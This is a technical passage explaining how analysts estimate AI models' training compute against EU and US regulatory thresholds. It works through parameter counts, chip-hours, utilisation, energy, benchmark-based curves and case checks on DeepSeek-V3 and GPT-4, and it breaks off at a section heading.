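The same calculation is much more informative for the American state laws, which set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training would need about 321 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, nearly nine times the highest count in the table, so an outsider can be fairly confident that pre-training did not reach it.

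### Finding the number of parameters

For an open-weight model, N is the easier of the two numbers to find. The configuration file published with the weights lists the number of layers, the width and the other dimensions, from which the analyst can calculate the parameter count. The analyst can also load the model in software and count the parameters directly. As a quick check, N for a standard dense model is approximately 12 × layers × width². Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, which gives 406 billion.

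For a mixture-of-experts model, the file also lists the number of experts and how many the model uses for each token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them per token, plus one always-active shared expert, according to news.at. If all the experts are the same size, the published totals imply about 8 billion parameters per expert and 12 billion in the parts that every token passes through. Five experts and those common parts make up the 52 billion active parameters. An analyst who multiplied the total parameter count by the share of experts in use would get about 41 billion active parameters and underestimate the compute.

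Closed models have no public configuration file, so outsiders look for signs of size in how a model behaves and what it costs.

#### Price and serving cost

Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a larger model costs more to serve. If the developer sells access at or above cost, the price puts an upper limit on N. To calculate that limit, the analyst has to assume what the chips cost per hour and how efficiently they run.

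Mistral Large 4 shows how far off a size estimate based on price can be, since Mistral AI publishes both figures. The company charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. If a chip costs $3 an hour and runs at 30% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the input price would cover the computing cost of a model with up to 126 billion active parameters, and the output price would cover one with up to 378 billion. The model has 52 billion, so these limits are about 2.4 and 7 times the true figure.

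The output price gives a worse limit on model size, partly because chips generating text spend much of their time moving parameters out of memory and so run well below 30% of their peak speed. Profit margins also raise the limit. If a developer sells below cost, its model can be larger than the limit.

#### Output speed

To generate a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. An analyst who knows how fast the hardware can read memory can therefore use the number of tokens per second to set another upper limit on N. For example, a group of chips that reads 25 terabytes a second and produces 100 tokens a second for one user can read at most 250 gigabytes per token. That is enough for 125 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, 250 billion in 8 bits or 500 billion in 4 bits.

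The number format alone therefore leaves a fourfold range, and outsiders usually don't know how many chips serve each request either. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check in a single pass. This makes the large model look faster, and therefore smaller, than it is.

#### Factual recall

A newer approach, used in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), estimates a closed model's parameter count from its factual capacity, the amount of factual knowledge it can reproduce. The idea is that a model can work out many answers by reasoning but has to store obscure facts in its parameters. Its comparison includes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and open models such as Llama 3.1 70B.

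The main difficulty in estimating compute is that a mixture-of-experts model can store facts in all its experts, including those it does not use for a given token. Recall is therefore likely to reflect total size, while the formula uses active size. The ratio of total to active parameters is about 6 for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 (300 billion parameters, 47 billion active), about 20 for Mistral Large 4 and 31 for Trinity Large. Even if an outsider knew that a closed model had exactly a trillion parameters, its active parameters could number anywhere from 33 to 157 billion at these ratios, nearly a fivefold range before allowing for any error in the recall estimate. The training data also affects recall, since a model trained on more encyclopaedic text may recall more facts than another of the same size.

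#### The width leak of 2024

For a time, some developers' interfaces revealed part of the architecture. In 2024, researchers showed they could work out the internal width of some closed models by sending many queries and analysing the probabilities that the interface returned. A model calculates the scores for its whole vocabulary from a single list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. With enough sets of scores, the researchers could work out how many independent numbers had produced them, which gave the width.

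Providers responded by restricting the features that made this possible, in particular using detailed token probabilities together with a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. An analyst can't count on the method working today.

Even an exact width leaves the parameter count uncertain. A dense model with a width of 8,192 would have about 48 billion parameters if it had 60 layers and 81 billion if it had 100. If the model is a mixture of experts, the count also depends on the number and size of the experts, which can't be determined from the width.

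### Finding the number of training tokens

The best source for D is the developer's technical report, provided the analyst checks which training stages the figure covers. Meta, for instance, describes training Llama 3.1 405B on longer texts after pre-training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. If that figure excludes the longer-text stage, and the stage used about 5% as many tokens, the simple estimate would rise by about 2×10^24 FLOP. Tokens that a model generates during reinforcement learning need a separate calculation.

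Without a disclosed figure for training data, model size is little help in estimating compute, because developers choose very different amounts of data. Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 training tokens per parameter, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes its size as roughly the best use of its training budget. Meta trained its smaller models for much longer because this makes them perform better for the same running cost. Trinity Large had about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had about 21,000 tokens per parameter. Mistral Large 4 would reach the EU threshold at a ratio of about 620, so the ratio doesn't rule that out.

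The public summaries of training data required by the AI Act are another possible source. The Commission published the template for them on 24 July 2025, according to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A size band in such a summary gives the analyst a lower and an upper limit for D, but it can show whether a model exceeds the threshold only if both limits put the model on the same side. For Mistral Large 4, the band would have to end below 32 trillion tokens or begin above it. To match the 30% accuracy that the Commission expects of providers, a band centred on 32 trillion could be no wider than about 22 to 42 trillion.

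Broad bands are therefore most useful for models far from the threshold. A band with no upper limit can help show that a model is above the threshold, but never that it is below. For example, if a summary reported more than 10 trillion tokens, that would be enough to put pre-training above 10^25 FLOP only for a model with at least 167 billion active parameters.

A dataset can also be much smaller than D if the developer trained on it many times. For images, audio and video, the number of tokens depends on how the developer converts the data into tokens.

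For a closed model, the errors in N and D multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates 100 billion active parameters, give or take a factor of two, and 20 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. The central estimate is 1.2×10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. If both errors go the same way, the true figure could be as low as 2×10^24 or as high as 7.2×10^25. Treating the errors as independent narrows the range to between about 3.3×10^24 and 4.4×10^25, but the threshold is still well inside it. Epoch AI's least certain category is for estimates that depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities, and it includes Epoch's figure for GPT-4.

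## Estimating from chips, time and utilisation

When a developer keeps both the size of a model and the amount of training data secret, an analyst may still be able to find out which chips trained it and for how long. The estimate is then

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in the operation count), L is the length of the run in seconds and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that goes into useful training operations. The European Commission calls this the hardware-based approach, or hardware count for short.

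Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100 has a peak speed of 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25×10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

OpenAI disclosed the chip type and the number of chip-days, while Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format and 30% utilisation. Most of the possible error in the result comes from assumptions like these.

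### Finding the chips and the running time

The formula needs only the product of N and L, which developers often report directly as chip-hours. If the number of chips is known but the duration is not, a rough guide from Erben and colleagues is that the largest training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year.

A release date is weak evidence of when training ended. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed a 60-day gap between the end of training and publication when they had no better information. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

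Filling a gap with a typical value from older models is also risky. Epoch AI found that, among the models with the most training compute, the number of chips grew about 1.7-fold a year and training time about 1.5-fold. On that trend, an analyst who used the chip count of a comparable model from two years earlier would underestimate the number of chips by almost a factor of three.

Dividing a stated training cost by an hourly price per chip gives chip-hours, but choosing the price is difficult. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud rental prices were on average twice as high as costs based on buying the hardware and depreciating it. They also warn that their chip-hour figures could be off by a factor of three. For some models, they calculated chip-hours from an existing estimate of training compute, so converting those costs back into compute just recovers the original estimate.

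### Why chips run below their peak speed

Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60%. Utilisation is below 100% partly because a chip can multiply numbers faster than its memory can supply them, so it is idle part of the time. Chips that share a model also have to exchange results over a network, and some calculations can't start until others have finished.

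Frequent hardware failures can have little effect on utilisation. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

Reported utilisation varies. Epoch AI lists 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and Cottier and colleagues give 48% for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. Utilisation may be rising slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models.

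If the other three terms are right, an analyst who assumes 40% utilisation when the true value is between 30% and 50% will be off by at most 25% of their estimate. That is within the 30% margin the Commission allows providers. If the true value could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the error could reach 50%.

### Choosing the right peak speed

Datasheets list several peak speeds for the same chip, and using the wrong one can cause a much larger error than a poor guess at utilisation.

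The first thing to check is the number format. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Older chips can be harder to judge. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, the circuits built for multiplying large grids of numbers. That alone could change the estimate fourfold.

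Many training runs mix number formats. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format and accepting that the result may be too high. This works for an upper bound but gives a poor central estimate unless the analyst also adjusts the utilisation. If a chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, a run that achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak achieves only 20% of the 8-bit peak, so pairing the 8-bit speed with the 40% figure doubles the estimate.

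Datasheets also quote speeds for sparse arithmetic. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four parameters are zero, and the quoted speed counts the skipped operations as if performed. An asterisk often marks these figures, which Epoch AI considers relevant only to running a finished model. StorageReview's *How DeepSeek R1 overcame hardware limitations to deliver AI breakthroughs* lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in 16-bit formats. The speed for ordinary training is half that, about 989 trillion. The same table gives 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so an analyst who used that figure for a 16-bit run would get a compute estimate four times too high.

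### What "utilisation" refers to

Monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time the chip was running any program. It can be 100% while the chip performs only a third of the operations it could, and using it in the formula would then triple the estimate. Erben and colleagues add that the figure can't be used to distinguish between two programs sharing a chip, such as one training a model and another running a different model.

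The right measure is model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of tokens processed per second times the operations each token requires, divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. Some developers instead report hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts the operations spent recomputing activations. If a developer recomputes all of them, a hardware figure of 53% corresponds to a model figure of 40%. The model figure is the one to use because recomputation doesn't count towards the EU threshold.

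A developer needs the model's size and token throughput to calculate model FLOP utilisation, so a hardware count that uses the developer's own utilisation figure partly repeats the operation count. If the two methods then agree, that mainly confirms that the developer did the arithmetic correctly. For an independent check, the analyst should take utilisation from comparable runs by other developers.

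### Chip-hours at the threshold

As with the operation count, an analyst can turn the formula round and ask how many chip-hours it would take to reach the threshold:

chip-hours = threshold ÷ (3,600 × H × U)

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours.

| Chip and utilisation (16-bit) | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Time with 10,000 chips | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP |
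|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 30% | 9.4 million | 39 days | 94 million |
| H100 at 40% | 7.0 million | 29 days | 70 million |
| H100 at 50% | 5.6 million | 23 days | 56 million |
| A100 at 40% | 22 million | 93 days | 223 million |

The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. The H100 figures halve if training uses 8-bit numbers and achieves the same share of the higher 8-bit peak.

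Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough test of these numbers. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s and reported using 3.8×10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 H100s would take about 68 days to do that much computation, which is within the usual two to four months.

The calculation can also support a claim that a model is below a threshold. With 800 H100s, a developer would need a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A company that has never had access to more than a few hundred such chips is therefore unlikely to have trained a model above that threshold from scratch. It could still have started from someone else's model, whose training compute also counts.

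### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* stated that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s and cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Many people found this hard to believe. The H800 is a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips.

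Some of the doubts arose because DeepSeek-V3 did considerably better on benchmarks than Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Epoch AI attributes the gap to algorithmic progress, since DeepSeek-V3 had several architectural improvements that the Llama model lacked.

The hours can be tested because DeepSeek also published what the operation count needs. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

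6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Running at full 16-bit speed for 2.788 million hours, H800s would perform

(2.788×10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89×10^14) ≈ 9.9×10^24 FLOP

The first number is 33% of the second, which is ordinary utilisation for a large run. The reported hours include 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Without them, pre-training utilisation is 35%.

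At 30 to 50% utilisation, the run would have needed roughly 1.8 to 3.1 million H800-hours, so DeepSeek's figure is towards the high end of the expected range. A claim of 500,000 hours would have failed the test, because the chips would have had to run at 185% of their 16-bit peak.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result using general formulas, which predict 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The agreement is a little lucky, because the prediction applies a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter to the model's total of 671 billion parameters, and this happens to give a dataset close in size to the one DeepSeek used.

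#### The same run at other peak speeds

DeepSeek-V3 also shows how much utilisation depends on the choice of peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and the H800 comes in two versions. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* presumes that DeepSeek had the faster SXM version, while Epoch AI assumes the slower PCIe version, with an 8-bit peak of 1.5×10^15 FLOP/s. The table uses the operation count of 3.3×10^24 FLOP and all the reported hours.

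| Assumed version | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| H800 SXM | 33% | 17% |
| H800 PCIe | 44% | 22% |

Epoch AI gets about 23% for the last case because it considers only the 55 days of pre-training. The technical report's mention of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in a server, fits the SXM version better.

None of these percentages changes the operation count, but the choice of peak would matter a great deal to an analyst who knew the chip-hours and not the model's size or training data. If that analyst had heard that DeepSeek trained in 8-bit numbers and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak, they would estimate 7.9×10^24 FLOP, about 2.4 times the operation count and close to the European threshold. The usual range of 30 to 50% fits DeepSeek-V3 only when measured against the 16-bit peak.

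Six times the active parameters gives 222 billion operations per token, which is slightly low. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a summary of the company's methods, gives 250 billion, presumably because it includes attention and other work that the simple formula omits. The higher figure puts pre-training at 3.7×10^24 FLOP and utilisation at 39% of the SXM version's 16-bit peak.

#### What the check proves

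The check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but the token count and the hours come from the company. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and hours as it reported, the implied utilisation would be the same.

However, DeepSeek's reported figures would have to be far off for the model's training compute to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP. With 37 billion active parameters, pre-training would need 45 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, three times the reported number. To reach it in the reported hours, the SXM chips would have had to run about three times as fast as DeepSeek's other figures imply, which is slightly above their 16-bit peak and about half their 8-bit peak.

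#### The separate dispute about spending

Much of the argument over DeepSeek concerned its total hardware, which critics pointed out appeared to be worth far more than its $5.6 million training bill. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

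Both figures can be right, because DeepSeek's report describes a run on 2,048 chips and explicitly leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Its narrower figure is more relevant for a threshold check, although it would have to include any compute used to generate private training data.

An analyst with only the SemiAnalysis figures would have learned very little about DeepSeek-V3. The 20,000 H100s and H800s could have performed about 3.8×10^25 FLOP in 55 days at 40% utilisation, more than ten times the compute used to train the model.

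### GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor the hardware, so there is no operation count to compare with. The estimate rests on second-hand reports. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong for about 25,000 A100s, and the usual account is that training lasted some 95 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed

25,000 × (8.2×10^6) × (3.12×10^14) ≈ 6.4×10^25 FLOP

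At a utilisation of one third, this gives 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold. Utilisation of 30 to 50% gives 1.9 to 3.2×10^25 FLOP.

Utilisation would have to fall below 16% to bring the total under 10^25 FLOP, and even GPT-3's training run reached 25%. If the reports are accurate, GPT-4 therefore exceeded the threshold. The reported chip count and training time are the main uncertainty. If GPT-4 was instead trained on 15,000 chips for 60 days, the total at one-third utilisation would be 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

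Many other published figures go back to the same source, so they don't provide independent support. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. By their method, an A100 costs roughly $30,600, including its share of the server and network, so $800 million corresponds to about 26,000 chips. The cost estimate was probably calculated from the reported chip count, in which case it can't confirm that count.

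### What data centres reveal

Large clusters are hard to hide. Building and environmental permits may state how much power a site will draw or generate, and satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and substations, along with roughly when construction finished. Companies also announce chip purchases. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could combine satellite images, remote sensing and energy tracking to find undeclared clusters.

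To get from megawatts to chips, an analyst needs to know how much power each chip accounts for. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by two factors, 1.82 for the rest of the server and 1.08 (as of 2025) for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so

700 × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1,380 watts per chip

A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 73,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation they would perform 2.5×10^24 FLOP a day and reach the European threshold in four days. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so using the H100's figures for a site with newer chips would underestimate its maximum compute.

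The table shows how little power is enough to reach the thresholds with H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Length of run | Chips and power for 10^25 FLOP | Chips and power for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,800 chips, 13 MW | 98,000 chips, 134 MW |
| 90 days | 3,300 chips, 4.5 MW | 33,000 chips, 45 MW |
| One year | 800 chips, 1.1 MW | 8,000 chips, 11 MW |

Power capacity is rarely enough to tell whether a model's training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because almost any serious AI developer can draw a few megawatts for three months. Satellite images are more useful at 10^26 FLOP. For example, xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. That makes Epoch AI's later finding that Grok-3 exceeded 10^26 FLOP credible but doesn't prove it, since xAI could have used the cluster for something else.

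A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had the same problem with scale. It required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, but a cluster a tenth of that size could reach the European threshold in a month.

#### Why a cluster gives only an upper limit

A cluster's capacity is an upper limit on the compute it contributed to a model, and the actual contribution may be much smaller. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, but it used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1 405B, less than 5% of that number. The rest were available for serving products, ranking posts or training other models. A newly built site may also have power for chips that haven't arrived yet.

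Even a cluster devoted to a single model is used much of the time for work that the law doesn't count. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2, once experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning are included. For BLOOM, the final run used only 37% of the project's energy. If a cluster performed 2×10^25 FLOP while a developer worked on one model, the final run could have taken anywhere from 5×10^24 to 1.7×10^25. Some of the compute outside the final run, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the legal total, so the analyst can't compare the final run alone with the threshold.

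A model's training compute can also exceed the ceiling estimated for one site, because developers can rent extra capacity or divide training among several sites. The images won't show whose model is running. To conclude from hardware that a model is below the threshold, an analyst would need to account for all the computing available to its developer, including rented chips that may appear only in a cloud provider's records.

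A lower bound needs evidence about the run itself. If a company states that it trained a particular model on 20,000 H100s for at least 60 days, the analyst can assume a cautious 20% utilisation and get 2×10^25 FLOP. A statement about the company's total stock of chips would not give a lower bound.

### Checking against energy use

A reported energy figure gives another route to chip-hours. Unlike power capacity, energy use reflects how long the chips actually ran. Cottier and colleagues calculate it by taking the rated power of the chips and their servers, then adjusting for average draw and for losses in the building. They estimate that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average during training and that building losses add 10% at the largest technology companies. For an H100, this gives

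0.7 × 1.82 × 0.75 × 1.1 ≈ 1.05 kilowatt-hours for each hour of training

Reaching 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation would therefore take about 7.4 gigawatt-hours. At other companies, for which Cottier and colleagues assume 25% losses, it would take about 8.4 gigawatt-hours. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million H800 hours would take roughly 3.3 gigawatt-hours if an H800 draws as much power as an H100.

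The conversion depends heavily on the chip. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google's TPUs draw 43% of their rated power on average. An analyst who assumed 75% for a model trained on TPUs would underestimate the chip-hours by a factor of about 1.7.

The AI Act requires technical documentation to include a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which Erben and colleagues suggest the AI Office could use to check a provider's compute estimate. Outsiders usually see only what a company publishes, often its total energy use for a year across all its data centres. That total gives only another upper limit, and a very loose one if the company has other large businesses.

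An energy figure for one model can be much more revealing. Suppose a large technology company reports that a model took 8×10^24 FLOP to train on H100s and used 12 gigawatt-hours. That much energy corresponds to about 11.4 million chip-hours, or 1.6×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The company's compute figure could still be right if the chips ran at about 20% of their peak, or if the energy figure includes experiments that don't count towards the threshold. The company's records of chip-hours and token throughput for the final run would show which explanation is correct.

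## Estimating from benchmark scores

Outsiders don't know the size, training data or chips used for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they do know the models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an analyst can estimate a closed model's training compute from how much other models needed to reach the same scores. This is the least precise of the three methods, and analysts fall back on it when a developer has published too little for the other two.

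### From a score to a compute figure

Epoch AI describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for the undisclosed model and for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute.
3. Find the undisclosed model's score on each curve, read off the compute, and take the median across benchmarks.
4. Test the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest.
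5. Combine the result with any evidence about the developer's chips or spending.

The curve is S-shaped because very weak models do no better than guessing and very strong ones get almost everything right. If s is the score as a fraction, C the training compute and m the power of ten at which a model scores 50%, the curve is

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a × (log₁₀ C − m)

The number a sets how steep the curve is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) puts it at 0.79 for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With a curve that steep, if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50%, a score of 60% corresponds to 3.3×10^25 FLOP.

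Small differences in score correspond to large differences in estimated compute. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, doubling compute raises a score by about 3.6 points, and changing the prompt can also move a score by a few points.

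Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrates the last step. Epoch AI used the model's benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that it cost "a few $10M's" to train. Erben and colleagues cite a cost of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, so $20–40 million would have paid for roughly 2.9 to 5.7×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate falls within that range, which makes it more credible than the scores alone would.

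Image and video generators have no common benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them by user preference. It judged OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to be above 10^25 FLOP because users preferred them to Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had enough chips. Such a comparison can suggest which side of the threshold a model is on but doesn't give a compute figure.

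### How large the errors are

Epoch AI tested its method on models with known compute. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
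| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method wrongly placed both models that were just below the European threshold above it. It put the other five on the correct side, but those were all a factor of at least 3.3 from the threshold. There were also only seven tests, and two of them were of the same model.

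If the estimates can be off by a factor of 2.2, it is unclear whether several well-known models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The estimates from benchmark scores are 1.6×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.2×10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o. If each estimate were 2.2 times too high, the first two models would be below 10^25, GPT-4 Turbo would be at 10^25 and GPT-4o would still be above it. If the estimates were five times too high, all four would be below.

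Scores are more useful for deciding which models to investigate. Epoch AI searched leaderboards for any model that did at least as well as the weakest one known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, then looked for better evidence on each. It estimated that 33 models were above the threshold and thought another 22 were below it but could not rule them out.

Owen's 2024 study *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* is the source of Epoch AI's S-shaped curves. Erben and colleagues cite it as evidence that compute predicts average performance over many tasks, if weakly, but is unreliable for single tasks. This is why the estimate is a median over many benchmarks.

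Later work supports the shape of the curve more than its precision. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best score developers can reach after post-training follows an S-curve as compute increases. On new data, the curve had a calibration error of 2.2%, a modest improvement over the 3.6% error of a baseline that ignored compute.

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all models, and 45% among models from major developers. Even after adjusting for release period and developer, they found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If that spread is symmetric, a compute estimate based only on MMLU-Pro would be wrong by a factor of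 more than 6.4 for one model in five.

### Why the comparison models must be equally efficient

The method assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) examined about 100 public models and found that this efficiency differs between model families. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and that Microsoft's used it 60.5 times as efficiently. By these estimates, a curve fitted to DeepSeek's models would overestimate the compute of a typical Microsoft model by a factor of about 26.

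For this reason, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It expected the closed models whose compute it was estimating to be more efficient than Llama 3.

Efficiency also improves over time, as developers find better algorithms and data. The usual measure is how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability, and estimates vary widely.

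The most cited figure, about 3 times a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about 3 times a year from the cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, though running costs are only indirect evidence about training.

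Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and modelled a model's position on it as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Three Llama families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

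That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a yearly factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute, the yearly factor fell to 2.7.

Estimates of catch-up progress are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score. That minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the author averaged the results. The yearly factors for individual score levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, though, and the author's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Catching up can be faster than progress among the leaders because followers can copy proven methods and train on a stronger model's outputs.

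In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, pre-training only | about 3 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3 times | 1.5–6.8 for GPQA Diamond |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | about 10 times | 2–50 |
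| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, author's overall view | about 20 times | 2–200 |

The higher figures may be more relevant near 10^25 FLOP, since many of the developers training models at that scale are catching up with the leaders. A single yearly factor may also be the wrong model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain from some innovations grows with the amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, its experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so they provide little direct evidence about models trained with ten million times more compute.

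### What an old curve does to an estimate

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a curve fitted to models t years older overstates a new model's compute by a factor of r^t.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Curve six months old | One year old | Two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 times | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 times | 4.5 | 20 | 400 |

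Suppose a two-year-old curve gives 5×10^25 FLOP for a new model, which is five times the European threshold. The corrected estimate would be 5.6×10^24 with an efficiency gain of 3 times a year, or 1.4×10^24 with a gain of 6 times a year. Both are below the threshold.

Dividing by the expected gain doesn't solve the problem, because the gain is so uncertain. Ho and colleagues' annual range of 1 to 50 becomes 1 to 2,500 over two years. It is better to fit a new curve to models released within a few months of the one in question. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model was newer than the others it had estimated this way.

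That is difficult for a model released in autumn 2026, such as Mistral Large 4. The Llama 3 generation is more than two years old, and newer open models with published token counts, such as Trinity Large at 1.3×10^24 FLOP, are often well below 10^25. The analyst would therefore have to extend the curve beyond its data to reach the threshold.

### When the scores themselves mislead

#### Tests that are too easy or too hard

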